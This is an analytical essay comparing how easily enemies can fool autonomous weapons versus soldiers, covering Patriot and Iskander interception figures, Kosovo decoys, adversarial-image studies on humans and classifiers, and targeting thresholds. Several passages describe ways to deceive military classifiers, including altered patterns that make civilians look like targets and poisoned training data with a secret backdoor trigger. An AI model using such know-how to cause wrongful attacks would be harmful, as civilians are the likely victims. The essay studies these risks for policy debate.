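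Sullivan and colleagues, a panel set up by the American Physical Society, examined the technical objections to Lewis and Postol's video analysis and found most of them weak. The panel also noted that the Army's 59% success rate in about 44 engagements implies roughly 26 successes and 18 failures, but Lewis and Postol had counted 26 to 28 failures in the filmed engagements alone. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement that was not filmed, the Army's figure would be too high. The panel did not measure the tapes itself. One member doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead, but he supported the main conclusion that the footage was useful evidence and the Army should have used it. Israeli officials, who had collected better data on the ground, reported at most one successful interception over Israel.

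Patriot probably performed far worse than the tests and early claims suggested, although its true success rate remains unknown. The enemy was not the only cause. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces one failure, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, to a software timing error that grew the longer the battery ran. The battery had been on for more than 100 hours when it looked in the wrong place for an incoming Scud. Longer tests could have found this fault without an enemy.

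Patriot also improved. During the war, the Army and Raytheon quickly changed its software to cope with the debris and the spiral paths, and they later replaced much of the system. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the new version hit 10 of 11 targets in development tests but fewer than half in tests that simulated combat. Officials praised its performance in the 2003 war with Iraq, but *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) points out that it met no Scuds there. Its score went up in 2003 at least partly because Iraq fired slower missiles that were easier to hit, and it struggled with cruise missiles that flew close to the ground.

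### Patriot and the Iskander

Twenty years later Patriot faced an enemy that did adapt to it. Ukraine uses it against the Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had modified its missiles to dive steeply or manoeuvre at the end of flight. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September, according to Ukrainska Pravda's summary of the article, *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025).

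Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal give longer-run figures in RUSI's *Iskander*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* adds figures for late 2026.

| Period | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |
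| September to November 2026 | about 331 | 26 | 8% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because it includes hypersonic missiles and relies on an outside estimate of how many Russia fired. Counts for the same month also differ. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the rate for August 2025 at 44%, not 37%. More importantly, the rate in October 2025 was close to its level before the summer. The summer may have been unusually good, in which case part of the later fall was a return to normal.

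The results also varied widely around the averages. In 36 of the 50 attacks between June and September, Ukraine intercepted nothing, and six attacks accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. Ukraine has only a few Patriot batteries, so some missiles hit areas with no defence against them. A single attack can also differ greatly from the trend. In September 2026 President Zelensky reported that air defences had stopped 60% of the ballistic missiles in an attack on Kyiv, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky*.

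Cranny-Evans and Kaushal consider three explanations for the decline. Russia may be firing the missile on a steeper path, which shortens its range but makes it faster. The force with which it can turn grows with the square of its speed, so a missile that falls twice as fast can turn four times as hard. Russia may also have improved the decoys the Iskander releases, perhaps by changing the software that generates false signals for the interceptor's radar. They find both explanations plausible but unproven. They doubt that Russia is overwhelming the defences with large salvoes, since Ukraine seems to do better when more Iskanders arrive together.

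The interception rate may also have fallen simply because Ukraine fires fewer interceptors at each missile. When Ukraine first received Patriot, it often fired two or three interceptors at each target, but the interceptor shortage has probably reduced this to one, according to Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*. If each interceptor has a 40% chance of success, independent of the others, one stops 40% of missiles, two stop 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and three stop 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Going from three interceptors to one would then roughly halve the interception rate even if Russia changed nothing.

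The interceptor shortage was already a problem in August 2025, when the interception rate was high, so it does not easily explain the sudden drop that autumn. It does explain much of the very low rate in late 2026. By then the war with Iran had used up large numbers of Patriot interceptors, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026), and the Pentagon was delaying deliveries to Ukraine. The 8% rate is better evidence of this shortage than of a Russian countermeasure. But Russia adds to the shortage by mixing drones and decoys with its missiles, so the defenders have to ration interceptors.

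Cranny-Evans and Kaushal note that defence against these missiles has improved markedly over the longer period since the 1991 Gulf War, partly because engineers worked on the failures of that war. They expect the Russian changes to lead to changes in Patriot, which will lead to more Russian changes. A single interception rate therefore shows only how the two sides compared when it was measured.

### Decoys, tyres and microphones

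Cases in which an enemy tries to fool target recognition come closer to the critics' argument, but the figures for them are less reliable. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces hid their vehicles and built decoys, including fake guns made from logs and old truck wheels. After the campaign, the Pentagon estimated that aircraft had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 guns and mortars. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had confirmed the destruction of 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns.

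NATO defended much higher numbers, and a search for wrecks will miss vehicles that the Serbs hauled away or repaired. It is also unclear how much of the gap was due to decoys, because pilots sometimes hit the same vehicle twice or misjudged the damage from high altitude. Still, the difference is too large for the pilots' claims to have been a reliable measure, and people rather than software chose most of the targets.

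Russia may have used car tyres to confuse image recognition in the war in Ukraine. In 2023 satellite photographs showed tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. Some observers thought they were there to protect the aircraft from small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation, that many image-recognition programs have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Some missiles compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target, and tyres might spoil the match. No one has published hit rates with and without tyres, so we don't know whether the trick works.

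Ukraine has also used microphones to locate low-flying Russian drones by their sound. According to Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, Russia responded by muffling its drones, and Ukraine then adjusted its detection software (*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, Lieber Institute, 2024). As step 3 predicts, the enemy altered the feature that the software relied on. Kwik gives no detection rates, so we can't tell how much the muffling reduced detection or how much the update restored it.

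The newest case is attack drones that steer themselves over the last stretch. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers added software that keeps the drone on its target after the link fails. Both armies have also put up defences that work against drones with or without this software, such as nets over supply roads and cages on vehicles. Decoys and camouflage work only if they deceive whoever picks the target, which is usually still a person. There seem to be no published hit rates comparing self-steering drones that met decoys or camouflage with those that did not. So there is little evidence of how well the kind of weapon that matters most to this debate recognises targets when the enemy is trying to deceive it.

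### The same record, read by a defender

A defender of these comparisons can accept all of this and point out that most of these weapons did not choose their own targets. Gunners picked the coordinates for Excalibur, and jamming disrupted the shell's navigation, not any ability to recognise a tank. A shell that goes off course can kill civilians, but not because it mistook them for combatants. The same is true of JDAM and HIMARS.

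Weapons under closer human control also lost accuracy, sometimes more than autonomous ones. In Kateryna Bondar's figures for Ukraine, where jamming is heavy, self-steering drones hit their targets far more often than manually controlled ones. This suggests that the enemy's adaptation hurt the human pilots more than the software. In Kosovo, trained pilots bombed decoys, and how easily people are fooled matters as much to the comparison as how easily machines are.

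Patriot, the closest of these weapons to an autonomous one, has no human record to compare with, because nobody can shoot down a Scud by hand in the seconds available. Its poor record in 1991 is therefore no evidence that soldiers would have done better.

The sample is biased as well, because reporters and auditors investigate weapons that disappoint. A weapon that keeps working, as the GBU-39 did for at least some months, attracts less attention. Some of the gap between claimed and actual performance also comes from exaggerated claims rather than enemy adaptation. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had overstated the performance of the F-117 aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs in 1991, or made claims that nobody could verify.

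These objections do not affect step 2 of the adversarial reply, and they weaken step 3 only slightly. Russian forces did choose which signals reached the receivers of Excalibur and the JDAM, and both weapons then missed far more often than before. A defender who relies on premise 3, that a weapon that errs less in tests will also err less in war, therefore needs a reason to think that the next weapon will be different. But step 4 is the claim that soldiers' performance falls less under the same pressure, and the record of these weapons cannot establish that. In the only direct comparison in that record, between drones with and without self-steering, the self-steering drones did better, although the comparison measured steering and not the choice of target.

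## Whether soldiers can be fooled in the same way

Step 4 of the adversarial reply is that soldiers' performance falls less than a weapon's when an enemy searches for their weaknesses. People can be fooled too, as when pilots over Kosovo bombed dummy guns, so critics have to show that tricks work less well on people than on machines. The best-developed exchange on this concerns false surrender.

### False surrender

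In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a weapon must judge whether people who raise their hands mean to surrender, which he thinks is much harder than recognising the gesture. He writes that people are good at reading one another's intentions because primates gained an advantage from knowing what others were about to do. A weapon without this ability would be "extremely vulnerable to being spoofed". Enemy soldiers could put up their hands whenever it found them and start fighting again once it had moved on. They could repeat the trick, because the weapon would have to be very confident that both the earlier surrender and the new one were false before it fired.

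Heller grants that judging whether a surrender is real is harder than recognising the signal, but he argues that a machine only has to do it as well as soldiers, who do it badly. Someone who feigns surrender usually has to expose himself, for instance by putting down his weapon, so Heller reasons that perfidy would have "died out long ago" if people could generally see through it. He cites *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013), which points out that weaker forces have feigned civilian or other protected status for decades, even centuries, to escape human-operated weapons. Soldiers also have to infer a man's intentions from his actions, such as reaching for the rifle he has just put down. Heller sees no reason why a machine couldn't spot that movement as quickly, and like Arkin he expects it to wait longer before firing. He concludes that there is "no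 obvious way" to compare people and machines at recognising perfidy, but no reason to expect a significant difference.

The history of perfidy shows that it sometimes works on people, but not how often. If a cornered fighter had a 5% chance of escaping by fighting and a 15% chance by pretending to surrender, he would pretend, even though the trick usually fails. If machines fell for it 60% of the time, four times as often as soldiers, the history of its use against soldiers would be the same. If nobody can compare the two rates, critics can't assume that soldiers do better, and Heller can't assume that soldiers and machines do about equally well.

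Heller and Sparrow also have different tricks in mind. Heller's point about waiting applies to an ambush, in which the attacker must eventually reach for a weapon and the army can accept losing a robot. Sparrow's enemy only wants the weapon to leave him alone. He never reaches for his rifle while the machine is watching, so waiting doesn't help. Soldiers on the ground can disarm such a man and take him prisoner, which Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will probably be unable to do. Someone who fakes surrender to soldiers therefore risks capture, while faking it to a drone only delays him a few minutes. This makes the trick more attractive against the drone even if drones and soldiers are equally good at spotting it. Bomber crews can't take prisoners either, so the soldiers' advantage comes from being on the ground rather than from human judgement. It shrinks if an army keeps soldiers beside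 its robots, as Arkin proposes.

### Testing machine tricks on people

Nobody seems to have measured how often soldiers or machines fall for a false surrender. Researchers have studied a simpler question, whether people also misread pictures that a computer has altered to fool image classifiers.

Nobody can calculate gradients for a brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested people on images designed to fool machines. They altered photographs to fool ten classifiers at once, after adding a stage to each classifier that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some pictures carried the same alteration upside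 down, which degrades a picture about as much but rarely fools a classifier.

Most people did worse on the altered pictures. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people scored lower than on the original photographs, and 22 of 35 scored lower than on the upside-down controls. With spiders and snakes the counts were 19 and 16 out of 24, and with broccoli and cabbage they were 21 and 23 out of 32. People with unlimited time generally gave the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people who can take a proper look may be harder to fool, or may be just as vulnerable to other tricks that nobody can derive from these classifiers.

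In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. (They also report a 38-person experiment with brief viewing, but its group sizes all match those of Elsayed and colleagues, so it is probably the same data.) In one of the new experiments, 389 people recruited online saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to say which version looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette.

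With the smallest changes, of 2 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, people chose the version that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but tiny, and their choices were not really errors, since the question had no right answer. In a separate test with much larger changes and no time limit, about 50 people had to tell cats from dogs. They got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

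The results so far favour the critics, but a third experiment found much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people animal photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories. When an ordinary classifier guided the alterations, people's answers hardly changed. When the classifier had been trained on attacks to make it harder to fool, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. People also named a new category chosen in advance 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. These alterations were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two unrelated photographs.

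This is a problem for critics because the same pictures fooled many different people, and the researchers found them with a computer. An army could in principle use a hardened classifier to design camouflage against human eyes. Its task would be harder, because Gaziv and colleagues could change every pixel, while an army controls only the surface of its own vehicles and a little of the scenery. Their viewers also had much less time than a soldier with binoculars, although viewing times between a tenth and four-fifths of a second made little difference. People still resisted better than machines, needing about twice as large a change as a comparable hardened classifier before they erred as often.

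### Errors that nobody could avoid

If 90% of people no longer see the original animal in a picture, it is doubtful whether the picture still shows it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the machines' poor score under attack comes from such pictures. Their best classifier correctly labelled 73.71% of 10,000 small pictures altered to fool it. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 it got wrong.

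On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the pictures that the classifier got wrong. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every picture the classifier got right, their overall score would be 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed what their labels said. For 39% of those, most of the three people made the same mistake as the classifier. The researchers' forecast for classifiers trained with unlimited computing also levelled off at about 90%, which suggests that neither people nor machines could score 100% on this test.

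Part of the machines' shortfall therefore comes from a fault in the test. Without the 727 pictures, the classifier's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that closing the gap with 2024 training methods, by adding computing power alone, would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years. Three raters from one team are a small sample, and the researchers warn that their figures do not show how well people would do against an attack aimed at people.

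An army can't discard trick cases in the same way. If it lets through a tank hidden under a canvas mock-up of a bus, it has made an error, even if any reasonable observer would have done the same. But the comparison between weapons and soldiers has to allow for such cases, because an error that both would make is no reason to prefer either.

### Newer comparisons, and the search nobody has run on a person

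Two more recent experiments also found people harder to fool. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which researchers laid geometric shapes over photographs of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, which is cruder than altering pixels and closer to hiding a truck behind netting. Six people stayed above 93% correct at every level of difficulty, while some classifiers often did much worse even at the easy level. A hardened classifier held up much better. The researchers had chosen that pattern of shapes because it worked well against some of the classifiers, which put the machines at a disadvantage.

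The most thorough comparison is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026). They used an image generator to search for pictures that two hardened classifiers labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They produced 1,008 such pictures using four classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

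If one of the classifiers classified pictures as people do, its answers should have matched theirs. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. This was true even for pictures on which all ten viewers agreed. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

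Those pictures targeted the four classifiers, not the people, so Reznik and colleagues also tried 17 hardened classifiers that weren't used to make them. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted ordinary attacks did not agree with people noticeably more often. Since the generated pictures have no correct label, the experiment measures agreement, not accuracy. But in a weapon, a classifier that labels a picture a race car when nearly everyone sees a lion is a serious problem.

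Research generally finds that people are not fooled in the same way as machines. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found systematic differences between people and models, with and without time limits. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that neural networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision" after a decade of work, but then makes the more careful claim that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. The evidence supports only the more careful claim, because in all of these experiments the researchers searched for weaknesses in machines and then showed the results to people.

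Nobody has run the opposite search, using thousands of rounds of trial and error to fool one person's vision. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person may have private weak spots, which remain hidden because it is so hard to target an individual in an experiment. The experiments therefore don't test people on the tricks that work best on them, as a fair comparison requires. But an enemy has the same difficulty. A weakness that nobody can search for is of little use in war, so soldiers may lose less performance than machines even if their worst-case error is just as high.

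### What a trick costs, and how many it fools

An enemy can easily test tricks meant for soldiers on its own troops. If a dummy gun looks real to them at 500 metres, it will probably look real to the other side. But someone who has spotted the dummy already knows it's fake, so each round of testing needs new viewers, and they get bored. With a captured weapon, the enemy can test ten thousand versions of the dummy overnight, and if the weapon's software doesn't change, it will respond to each version as if it had seen no others.

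The enemy may also be able to guess what will fool a machine. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone (2019), reports that people could reliably tell which label a machine had given to pictures made to fool it, including some that look like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), reports that agreement between people and machines was weak and depended on details such as which answers people could choose from. When the researchers controlled for these details, agreement fell to near chance. Guessing may provide a start, as it did for the Marines with their cardboard box, but an enemy with a captured weapon can find out for certain what fools it.

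Once the enemy has found a trick, it matters how many opponents will fall for it. Suppose each of the enemy's tricks has a 10% chance of working. If the enemy tries one on 100 soldiers who differ in eyesight, experience and mood, about 10 will fall for it. It is practically impossible that all 100 will, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9 to the power 100). If the enemy tries the same trick on 100 machines with identical software, in identical conditions, the trick will fool all of them or none. The average is still 10, because there is a 10% chance of fooling all 100. In a test that used tricks at random, the machines and the soldiers would therefore perform equally well on average.

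Machines and soldiers differ when the enemy can test tricks in advance. With one captured machine, it can try tricks until one works, which takes 10 attempts on average and no more than 22 nine times out of ten. That trick then fools all 100 machines in the fleet. Testing helps less against soldiers. If every trick fools a random tenth of people, finding one person who falls for a trick doesn't help the enemy predict whether the next person will. More realistically, some tricks fool more people than others. Suppose one trick in ten fools 40% of soldiers and the rest fool about 7%, which still averages 10%. An enemy that tests them all on its own troops can pick the best one and fool 40 soldiers out of 100 instead of 10.

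This example exaggerates the contrast. Machines with identical software see the trick from different angles and in different light, and even the 3D-printed turtle did not fool its classifier in every photograph. Soldiers are also less independent than in the example. They have similar eyes and the same training, and when one of them shouts that he sees a gun, the others are more likely to see one too. The soldiers who fired on the girls cutting grass in Afghanistan made their mistake as a group.

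### Varied fleets and extra sensors

Defenders can reply that an army need not put the same software in every weapon. Suppose it builds 100 machines, 25 with each of four models, and the enemy has captured only one kind. If a trick that works on that model has a 10% chance of working on each of the other models, it fools all 25 machines with the captured model and, on average, 7.5 of the rest, or about 33 in all.

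The result depends on how often a trick that fools one model also fools others, and this varies widely. The attack on KataGo, run unchanged, seldom beat other Go programs. But the pictures that Elsayed and colleagues made to fool ten classifiers also fooled two others between 57% and 89% of the time. At those rates, the varied fleet would lose 68 to 92 machines. Elsayed and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a picture that fools five models is more likely to fool a sixth.

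| Who faces a trick that the enemy has already tested | Number fooled out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Soldiers, if every trick fools a random 10% | 10 |
| Soldiers, if the best trick fools 40% | 40 |
| Machines with identical software | 100 |
| Four models, 10% chance of carrying over | 33 |
| Four models, 57% chance of carrying over | 68 |
| Four models, 89% chance of carrying over | 92 |

The 17 extra classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tried suggest that using different models could help. They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, less often than people did. The pictures were designed to divide classifiers of this kind, so the figure probably overstates how much they differ in general. Still, it shows that the difficulty comes from copying one machine many times, and that machines as a group do not have to be more alike than soldiers. However, the army has to develop and test four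 models instead of one, and three of them will probably do worse on ordinary cases than the best one. An enemy who captures all four can also look for a trick that works on each.

Extra sensors offer another defence, since paint that confuses a camera does not affect a radar. Suppose a weapon has a camera, a heat sensor and a radar, and a decoy has an independent 10% chance of fooling each one. If the weapon attacks only when all three indicate a tank, the decoy draws an attack just 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the same rule makes real tanks easier to hide. If the enemy also has a 10% chance of hiding a tank from each sensor, it will fool at least one, and so prevent an attack, 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The army could instead have the weapon attack when any two sensors indicate a tank, which makes both tricks fairly hard. Extra sensors would also help soldiers, who often have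 heat-sensing sights and radar operators of their own.

### Noticing the trick, and asking for help

A trick keeps working until its victims notice it. Sparrow points out that false surrenders to a machine might go unnoticed unless the machine records what happened or sends the footage to people who can recognise the deception. A patrol that accepts a false surrender and comes under fire knows at once that it was tricked, and the survivors will tell others.

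Soldiers do not always find out that they have been fooled, either. The pilots who bombed dummy guns in Kosovo went home believing they had hit real ones. Whether anyone notices a trick depends more on how close they are to the target and what evidence survives than on whether a person or a machine made the decision. A trick may be easier to discover from a drone's video than from the memory of a gunner several kilometres away.

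A soldier who is unsure can also look again, walk round to the other side or ask the sergeant. Some writers have proposed that a weapon should similarly contact an operator when it meets a case that its software can't resolve. Arkin's critics objected that this would make the weapon slower and less independent. It also requires the weapon to recognise which cases are difficult, and Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that this takes the same judgement as resolving them.

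Sparrow is writing about ethical judgements, but the point applies even more clearly to a classifier that an enemy is trying to fool. A weapon will usually request help when its confidence is low, but an enemy can choose inputs for which its confidence is high. On the most extreme pictures that Reznik and colleagues produced, the two competing classifiers each gave their own label an average probability of 99% against the other's. At least one of them was wrong, and neither would have triggered a request for help. KataGo's estimated chance of winning similarly stayed high until its ring of stones was nearly lost. A weapon could compare the answers of several different models and request help whenever they disagree. This would have caught those particular pictures, but the enemy could then look for inputs that fool all the models.

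Soldiers often can't use their ability to look again. Combat can leave them with little more time than viewers had in the experiments with brief pictures, and those viewers made mistakes that people with unlimited time avoided. Soldiers are also poor at staying alert. Sparrow notes that drone crews are extremely bored most of the time, and that fatigue and error cause many drone accidents. A machine does not get bored and can wait, but waiting helps only if more information will arrive. A second look from the same angle with the same software will usually give the same wrong answer, and a drone diving at its target has no time to look from the side.

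### How fast a correction spreads

Machines have a clear advantage once someone has understood the trick. An army can send new software to every weapon in a fleet overnight, and the update stays in place. Soldiers learn unevenly. Some miss the briefing, some forget it, and experienced units go home, leaving new ones that may fall for the same trick.

Most of the delay comes before the update, because someone has to notice the failure, collect examples, retrain the classifier and check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else. A mistake in the update reaches every machine overnight. Soldiers can skip most of these steps, since one sentence over the radio can warn them that the enemy is putting dummy guns in orchards, with no training data needed. They may also apply the warning to a dummy gun in a barn. By contrast, the Go programs that had trained on one form of the ring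 attack lost to a slightly different one.

Soldiers can also overcorrect after being deceived. Sparrow observes that troops who have suffered a false surrender are unlikely to respect the next one, which may be real. An army can test a software update for this kind of overreaction before sending it out, but it can't test the rumours that spread among soldiers.

Suppose again that a tested trick fools every machine in a fleet but only 10% of soldiers, and that the enemy uses it equally often against both. The machines then make fewer errors overall only if they are corrected in less than roughly a tenth of the time that soldiers take to learn. The jamming-resistant version of the JDAM followed about three months after the bomb first reached Ukraine. If a fleet of machines took that long to correct, it would make fewer errors only if soldiers kept falling for the trick for more than two and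 a half years. If the correction took one day, the fleet would make fewer errors as long as soldiers needed more than ten days to learn.

The enemy will also look for new tricks after each correction. If it finds one every 30 days and the army takes 3 days to correct each, the whole fleet is vulnerable a tenth of the time, which is about as bad as having a tenth of the soldiers fooled all the time. The fleet does more than three times worse than the soldiers if each correction takes 10 days, and three times better if it takes one.

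## Which errors an enemy wants to cause, and who is harmed

If one trick fools a whole fleet of machines, the fleet will keep making the same error, but that error may hurt only the army that owns the machines. The comparative argument is mainly about sparing civilians. If an enemy tricks a weapon into flying past tanks, its owner may lose a battle, but defenders of the argument can still say that the weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers would.

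Critics need to show which errors an enemy would cause and who those errors would harm, because step 3 of the adversarial reply is only that the weapon will fail. An enemy mostly wants its own troops and vehicles to survive, so it will put most of its effort into hiding them. The Marines with the cardboard box and the Russian forces that muffled their drones were both hiding. Decoys do draw fire, but an attacker who bombs a dummy gun made of logs usually wastes the bomb and kills nobody. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, Kwik (2024) accepts that hiding from such a system "involves little additional risk toward civilians".

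### A thousand vehicles

Suppose an area contains 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones, and a machine and a group of soldiers each have to decide which to attack. When the enemy does nothing to cause errors, the machine attacks 90 of the military vehicles and 9 of the civilian ones, while the soldiers attack 80 and 45. In this invented example, the machine is better both at attacking military vehicles and at sparing civilian ones.

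| What the enemy does to fool the machine | Military vehicles the machine attacks | Civilian vehicles the machine attacks | Civilian vehicles the soldiers attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 9 | 45 |
| Hides its own vehicles | 40 | 9 | 45 |
| Makes civilian vehicles look military | 90 | 180 | 45 |

When the enemy hides its vehicles, the machine makes 69 errors, missing 60 military vehicles and wrongly attacking 9 civilian ones. If the hiding doesn't affect the soldiers, they make 65 errors, fewer than the machine. But the machine still attacks only a fifth as many civilian vehicles as the soldiers do, so the hiding doesn't weaken the argument that it is better for civilians.

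Hiding could still lead to some civilian deaths if the army keeps searching until it has destroyed a set number of vehicles. To destroy 90 while finding only 40% of them, the machine has to search an area with 225 military vehicles and, if the mix stays the same, 2,025 civilian ones. It will wrongly attack about 20 of the civilian vehicles. Soldiers who find 80% can stop after about 1,013 civilian vehicles but will wrongly attack about 51 of them, so the machine still has a lead, though a smaller one.

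Making civilian vehicles look military is much more damaging. Suppose the enemy has a pattern that makes the machine attack 90% of the civilian vehicles that carry it, and puts it on k of them:

wrongful attacks = 0.01 · (900 − k) + 0.90 · k = 9 + 0.89k

An enemy must alter 192 vehicles to cause about 180 wrongful attacks, but only 41, fewer than one in twenty of the civilian vehicles, to erase the machine's lead over the soldiers. The figure of 41 assumes that the soldiers ignore the pattern. A fair comparison would also let the enemy try to deceive the soldiers, for example by mounting dummy guns on civilian pickups. If the soldiers attacked half of these pickups, they would make 45 + 0.45k wrongful attacks, where k is the number of altered vehicles, and the machine would fall behind at 82 altered vehicles instead of 41.

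### When a commander lowers the threshold

The machine's wrongful attacks stay at 9 only if its owner doesn't change the threshold, the score above which the weapon attacks. A commander whose weapons miss 60 of 100 military vehicles has an obvious reason to lower the threshold.

Suppose the scores of civilian vehicles follow a bell curve, and the scores of military vehicles follow another of the same width but with a higher average. If we measure scores in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve) above the average civilian score, a threshold of 2.33 gives the machine's 9 wrongful attacks, because about 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average. For the machine to attack 90% of military vehicles at that threshold, their average score must be 3.61. Hiding lowers that average to 2.07, which leaves only 40% of military vehicles above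 the threshold. The table shows how wrongful attacks increase when the threshold is lowered to recover the others.

| Threshold | Military vehicles attacked, out of 100 | Civilian vehicles attacked, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 40 | 9 |
| 1.65 | 67 | 45 |
| 1.23 | 80 | 98 |
| 0.79 | 90 | 193 |

At a threshold of 1.65, the machine attacks 45 civilian vehicles, the same number as the soldiers. To find as many military vehicles as the soldiers do, it has to attack 98 civilian ones, even though the enemy has not altered any civilian vehicles.

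Real scores don't follow such neat curves, and the harm depends on the commander choosing to change the threshold. An army could forbid such changes after testing and accept the missed tanks. Soldiers who keep missing the enemy may also start to fire more readily. Still, the example shows that critics don't have to assume the enemy wants civilians dead.

Some evidence suggests that armies lower thresholds when they run short of targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes an Israeli program that, according to intelligence officers, rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Officers approved the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He also said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more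 broadly, the program started to list police officers and civil defence workers.

According to the officers, the army approved the program after checking a sample of several hundred targets and finding about 90% of them correct. A check like that measures the error rate at the threshold then in use, and doesn't show what the rate would be at a lower one.

The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants, and says that an analyst independently examines each target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia, also describes the magazine's claims as contested, but agrees about the effect of a threshold. With a good system, a high threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one "could result in an effectively indiscriminate campaign". The officer blamed superiors who demanded more targets, and did not say that Hamas had fooled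 the program. His account therefore supports only one step in the critics' argument, that a shortage of targets can lead an army to lower its standard.

### Why an enemy might want the weapon to fire

Some enemies may want wrongful attacks for their own sake. In a piece for the Lieber Institute, Kwik imagines an army that occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. A market vendor hands out turtle figurines, and the guns kill dozens of people carrying them home. The army's enemy had smuggled in the figurines, whose shells had a pattern that made the guns misclassify them as rifles, like the turtle that Athalye and colleagues printed in 2017. Public outcry forces the army to withdraw all its sentry guns, and it takes weeks to discover the cause.

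The enemy's aim here is to discredit the weapon's owner. Kwik argues that weaker forces have often gained from civilian deaths, which can break up alliances and turn a population against an occupier. The turtles would cost such a force little, and the victims would blame the occupying army. Nobody could have foreseen the errors from the guns' perfect record before that Friday. Soldiers at the same post would almost certainly have seen toy turtles, since the patterns that fool classifiers barely affect people.

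An enemy might also want the weapon to waste its ammunition. A swarm of drones could attack buses or trees, and the enemy may not care which, because either way the swarm has less ammunition left for the enemy's tanks. Kwik's historical example involves human planners. In the Second World War, the British fed false intelligence to Germany, which then mistakenly bombed civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from Germany's real targets.

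The enemy could also turn the weapon on its owner's troops, for instance by tampering with the training data so that the classifier mistakes friendly tanks for hostile ones. This is harder to arrange. Kwik suggests it would probably need a backdoor with a secret trigger, because otherwise the owner would notice early that its weapons attack each other.

The more specific the error an enemy wants, the harder it generally is to cause. A weapon will miss a soldier if it labels the soldier as anything else, but it will shoot a shopper only if it gives the shopper one particular wrong label. This supports the defenders' view that enemies will usually try to hide. But making the weapon worse in general, without choosing the errors, may be easiest of all, and it can also harm civilians. Kwik compares this to blinding a guided bomb with smoke, after which the bomb may hit its target, an empty field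 or a populated area.

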